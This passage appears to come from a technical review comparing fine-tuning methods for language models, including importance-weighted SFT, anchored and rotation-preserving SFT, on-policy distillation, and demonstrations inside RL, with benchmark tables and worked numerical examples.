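A two-choice game illustrates the possible gain. The left lever gives a reward of 1 half the time, and the right lever always does. If someone pulls at random and keeps only the successes, a third of the saved examples are left pulls. A model trained on them with SFT copies this ratio and earns an average reward of 5/6. iw-SFT gives the more common choice more and more weight until the model always pulls right, which is optimal.

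Qin and Springenberg point out that the model has collapsed to a single action, which happens to be the right one. With a small dataset, it may collapse to the wrong one. With only three saved successes, left pulls are in the majority 26% of the time, and unclipped weights would then drive the model to the worse lever. With 30 successes, the risk is about 2%. Basing each example's weight on the model's own probabilities can therefore amplify chance patterns in a small dataset.

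Their main experiment is one of the few tests of an altered SFT loss on a small dataset. They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on the 1,000 reasoning traces of s1, using the same training settings as s1. On AIME 2024, iw-SFT scored 66.7%, compared with 56.7% for ordinary SFT on the same traces. It also scored higher on GPQA-Diamond, 64.1% to 60.6%, and the two methods were almost equal on MATH500. The ten-point lead on AIME is a difference of three problems out of 30, and the SFT scores came mostly from earlier work rather than new runs. The theory also requires the probabilities of the model that wrote the traces, but these weren't available, so they used the starting model's instead.

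Wu and colleagues compared the two methods on 100,000 examples. DFT did better on four of five models, and iw-SFT did better on the fifth, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, scoring 39.6% against 37.2%. Neither comparison shows how iw-SFT behaves as training on a small dataset lengthens.

*Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) borrows PPO's clipping instead of changing how much each example counts. In effect, every target token gets an advantage of 1, and its gradient stops once its probability has risen by a set fraction above its value in an old copy of the model, which is refreshed during training. With a limit of 20%, a token at probability 0.01 would need at least 22 refreshes to reach 0.5 if no update overshot the limit. A token already at 0.9 can't rise by 20%, so clipping never affects it. Clipping therefore slows the learning of unlikely tokens, but repeated passes can still push their probabilities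 close to 1. The paper reports that its method trains in much the same way as iw-SFT and ends with better performance.

### Anchors to the starting model

Zhu, Su and colleagues (2025) argue in *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* that DFT also creates a harmful feedback loop. As the model grows more confident in some training examples, those examples gain weight and the rest lose it. In their medical experiments, this feedback moved DFT models far from their starting point, as measured by KL divergence. Their method, ASFT, adds a penalty of $0.05 \times D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$ to the DFT loss, where $\pi_0$ is the starting model.

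They compared all four combinations of reweighting and anchoring. The medical models started from Llama-2-7B and trained for three epochs on multiple-choice questions. The mathematics models started from Qwen2.5-7B and trained for one epoch. The table gives average percentage accuracy, recalculated from the individual benchmark scores because a few of the published averages don't match them.

| Method | Medical, 10,000 examples | Medical, 100,000 | Mathematics, 10,000 | Mathematics, 100,000 |
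|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 31.4 | 31.4 | 12.6 | 12.6 |
| SFT | 33.4 | 35.7 | 16.7 | 19.2 |
| SFT with KL penalty | 31.0 | 31.9 | 16.8 | 19.2 |
| DFT | 29.2 | 38.1 | 27.4 | 26.8 |
| ASFT | 42.0 | 40.0 | 28.8 | 30.5 |

The KL penalty alone made no difference in mathematics and wiped out most of SFT's medical gains, which suggests that SFT's problem is not simply moving too far from the starting model. Reweighting alone (DFT) helped in mathematics but not on the smaller medical set, and only the combination (ASFT) helped everywhere. With 10,000 mathematics examples, however, adding the KL penalty to DFT helped little. The medical gain also shrank slightly as the data grew tenfold, which is odd for a method that is supposed to learn facts better. The smallest set here has 10,000 examples, so the experiment can't show whether ASFT would still work over dozens of passes through a few hundred.

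*Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* places the anchor in the weights and restricts it to part of them. The method uses singular value decomposition to find the directions in which each pretrained weight matrix $W_0$ acts most strongly. It then adds to the SFT loss, for each matrix, the penalty

$$\lambda \,\big\| U_k^\top (W - W_0) V_k \big\|_F^2,$$

where $U_k$ and $V_k$ hold the top $k$ output and input directions, and the double bars with subscript $F$ stand for the square root of the sum of squared entries. The penalty discourages changes to how the strongest input directions feed the strongest output directions, but leaves everything else free. The default $k$ is 768. Protecting very large blocks limited how much the model could learn, so a uniform anchor on all the weights was worse than a selective one.

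The benefit over ordinary SFT was consistent but small. Across the three models, the penalty raised average accuracy by 0.3 to 1.4 points on mathematics benchmarks and by 0.1 to 1.6 points on other subjects. The smallest model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, lost 6.2 points on other subjects with ordinary SFT and 4.6 with the penalty. Training with the penalty took 6% more GPU time. On the two Qwen models, DFT kept slightly more accuracy on other subjects than the penalty did, although it often shifted the models' internal representations further, so distance from the starting model was again an imperfect guide to forgetting.

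### A teacher scores the student's own answers

On-policy distillation combines RL's fresh samples with the detailed feedback of SFT. The student writes an answer, and a teacher model computes how likely it would have been to choose each of the student's tokens. For token $y_i$, the advantage is

$$A_i = \log \pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_i \mid x, y_{<i}) - \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x, y_{<i}).$$

If the student gives a token probability 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.05, the advantage is −2.30. If the teacher gives it 0.9, the advantage is +0.59. The advantage is zero when the two models agree. In the context where A follows 70% of the time and B follows 30%, a student whose teacher assigns those probabilities settles at 70% and 30%, even if it trains on that one context indefinitely.

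Lu (2025), in *On-Policy Distillation*, an article from Thinking Machines, tested how much repetition this allows. The teacher was Qwen3-8B-Base after RL on a mathematics dataset, and the student was the same model before RL. Lu trained the student on one randomly chosen calculus limit problem for 20 steps, with 256 answers per step. The student roughly matched the teacher's accuracy on AIME 2024, which shows that one prompt can be enough. The run was short compared with the one-problem RL runs, so it doesn't show that training stays stable.

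In a related experiment in the article, Lu sampled answers from Qwen3-32B to a broad set of prompts and ran SFT on the same model with those answers. At first the data matched the model perfectly, so the average update should have been zero. Yet instruction following declined at every practical learning rate. Lu attributes this to each finite batch differing slightly from the model's true probabilities. The first updates therefore move the model a little at random, and the fixed answers no longer match what it would produce. In on-policy distillation, new samples and a fixed teacher keep pulling the student back toward the teacher.

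Distillation can also repair a model after SFT, with the model from before SFT as the teacher. Lu trained Qwen3-8B on a mix of company documents and general chat. Its score on questions about the documents rose from 18% to 36%, but its instruction-following score fell from 85% to 79%. Distillation from the original Qwen3-8B on general prompts brought instruction following back to 83%, and the document score rose to 41%. This method is therefore practical for someone who has no stronger teacher.

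### One prompt for a thousand steps

Fu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models II*, extended training on one prompt, a mathematics problem, to 1,000 steps. The student was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, and the teacher was a version of the same model already improved through RL. The student wrote 64 new answers at each step, or 64,000 in total. A comparison run used about 17,000 problems. The table gives average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks.

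| Training prompts | Before training (%) | Step 300 (%) | Step 1,000 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 59.1 | 68.5 | 68.4 |
| About 17,000 | 59.1 | 69.8 | 72.1 |

Repeating one prompt did not make the student worse, as overfitting would have, but its score barely changed after step 300 while the other run kept improving. In shorter runs on other tasks, a single prompt closed 73% of the gap between student and teacher in programming, 66% in instruction following and 64% in tool use.

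To explain why training on one prompt helps so much, Fu and colleagues sorted the points that students reached in their answers into 200 clusters, based on the teacher's internal representations. Over 300 steps, answers to a single problem reached 71.5% of the clusters that training on the full set reached. Sixteen problems on different subjects reached 98.9% and matched the full set's accuracy. Sixteen problems from one group of similar questions did much worse, so variety mattered as well as number. The runs with 16 problems stopped at step 300, and their match with the full set might not last, given the full set's advantage from step 300 to step 1,000 in the longer run.

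A problem the student got wrong in every attempt worked about as well as one it always got right, whereas GRPO with a pass-or-fail reward would have given no training signal on either. Even a prompt that contained no problem and only opened the student's reasoning section worked nearly as well as real problems. However, *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the effect of removing the questions differs sharply between pairs of models.

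A further test separated the effect of new answers from that of the teacher's scores. Fu and colleagues sampled 64 answers from the student once and reused them in every update. Accuracy rose steadily for about 200 steps, each a pass over the same answers, and then stopped rising. With fewer distinct answers, accuracy was lower. So long training doesn't require fresh sampling if the feedback indicates when to stop adjusting the model. By contrast, when Fithian and colleagues ran SFT on 820 of a model's own solutions, validation loss rose after two epochs, though they measured loss and Fu and colleagues measured accuracy.

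Fu and colleagues also ran GRPO for 1,000 steps on the same prompt, sampling eight answers for each of 64 copies of it. On-policy distillation gained more than twice as much as GRPO, and it stayed ahead when they compared the two at equal numbers of generated tokens. GRPO soon ran out of feedback because nearly all its answers were correct, while distillation still had feedback because the teacher's probabilities for individual tokens differed from the student's.

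This experiment doesn't fairly test what one labelled example can teach, because its teacher had already learned from RL on many problems, as had Lu's, and gave feedback on every token of every answer. On-policy distillation can use a small set of prompts to pass on an existing skill without overfitting, but it can't produce that skill from a few labels if no suitable teacher exists.

One way around this is to train a model (the student) to learn from a copy of itself (the teacher) that is shown the worked solution. A small labelled dataset would then be enough. But *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* finds that this can help instruction-tuned models while harming models trained to reason at length. The damage grows with the amount of information hidden from the student and is greatest when the model has room for long answers. The paper links the damage to a loss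 of branching points, where several continuations are plausible. A teacher with the solution has little need to explore alternatives, and the student seems to learn to explore less too, even though it lacks the solution.

### How supervised training affects later RL

Developers often run SFT first and RL second, so a fix for SFT should also leave the model able to improve during RL. SimpleRL-Zoo, an early-2025 study of RL on open base models, found that more SFT steps beforehand led to worse results after RL. Kang and colleagues' later results on repeated SFT are consistent with this. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning*, report that models with strong scores after SFT often fail to improve in RL. They attribute this to the mismatch between the source of the SFT answers and the model being trained, and they give more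 weight to answers the model would be likely to write itself.

In *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning*, the researchers ran DAPO on mathematics problems after each kind of SFT. Their comparison suggests what to measure before starting RL. The table gives average scores for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on six mathematics benchmarks.

| Kind of SFT | One attempt, before RL (%) | At least one success, before RL (%) | One attempt, after RL (%) |
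|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 37.8 | 62.5 | 43.2 |
| iw-SFT | 38.5 | 61.5 | 42.5 |
| DFT | 35.8 | 53.7 | 37.3 |
| Rotation-preserving | 39.2 | 62.8 | 45.6 |

Ranking the four methods by the share of problems solved at least once gave the same order as ranking them by final accuracy. Single-attempt accuracy before RL did not, since iw-SFT started ahead of ordinary SFT and finished behind it. The share solved at least once also matched the final order exactly for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, and it misplaced only one pair for Llama-3.1-8B. We would expect this pattern if RL depends on differences between a model's answers. However, most of the pattern comes from the poor results of DFT, which finished last with all three models, and the differences among the other three methods are small.

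Too little SFT can also be a problem. Chu and colleagues found that RL failed on the original Llama model without SFT. A reasonable plan is therefore to use a small amount of SFT, enough to make success possible, and then start RL while the model's answers still vary. The evidence doesn't establish a number of SFT steps that would suit every dataset.

### Demonstrations inside reinforcement learning

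Another option is to use worked solutions during RL instead of before it. In the simplest version, each GRPO group includes one demonstration along with the model's own answers. For example, if the model writes eight answers and all are wrong, it learns nothing from them under ordinary GRPO. With a correct demonstration added, one of the nine answers is right, so the demonstration gets an advantage of +2.83 and each wrong answer gets −0.35.

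| Correct answers among the model's eight | Advantage of the demonstration |
|---|---|
| 0 | +2.83 |
| 2 | +1.41 |
| 4 | +0.89 |
| 7 | +0.35 |
| 8 | 0 |

The demonstration has the most influence when the model fails and none once it succeeds every time, which gives SFT a stopping point it otherwise lacks. But on a problem the model keeps failing, the demonstration retains its full weight in every epoch, and the model could still memorize the text or just its final answer. It would then succeed on that problem, and the demonstration would stop influencing training even if the model had not learned a method.

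UFT, a 2025 method, gives the model the first part of a worked solution and has it write the rest. It applies an SFT loss to the supplied part and RL to the part the model writes. As training proceeds, it shortens the supplied part until the model starts from the problem alone. Early on, the supplied part makes success more likely on problems the model would otherwise always fail. Later, the model trains entirely on its own answers, so it trains for fewer epochs on fixed text. On a small dataset, this should limit memorization of wording, but the model could still memorize final answers, as with any RL method that uses fixed labels.
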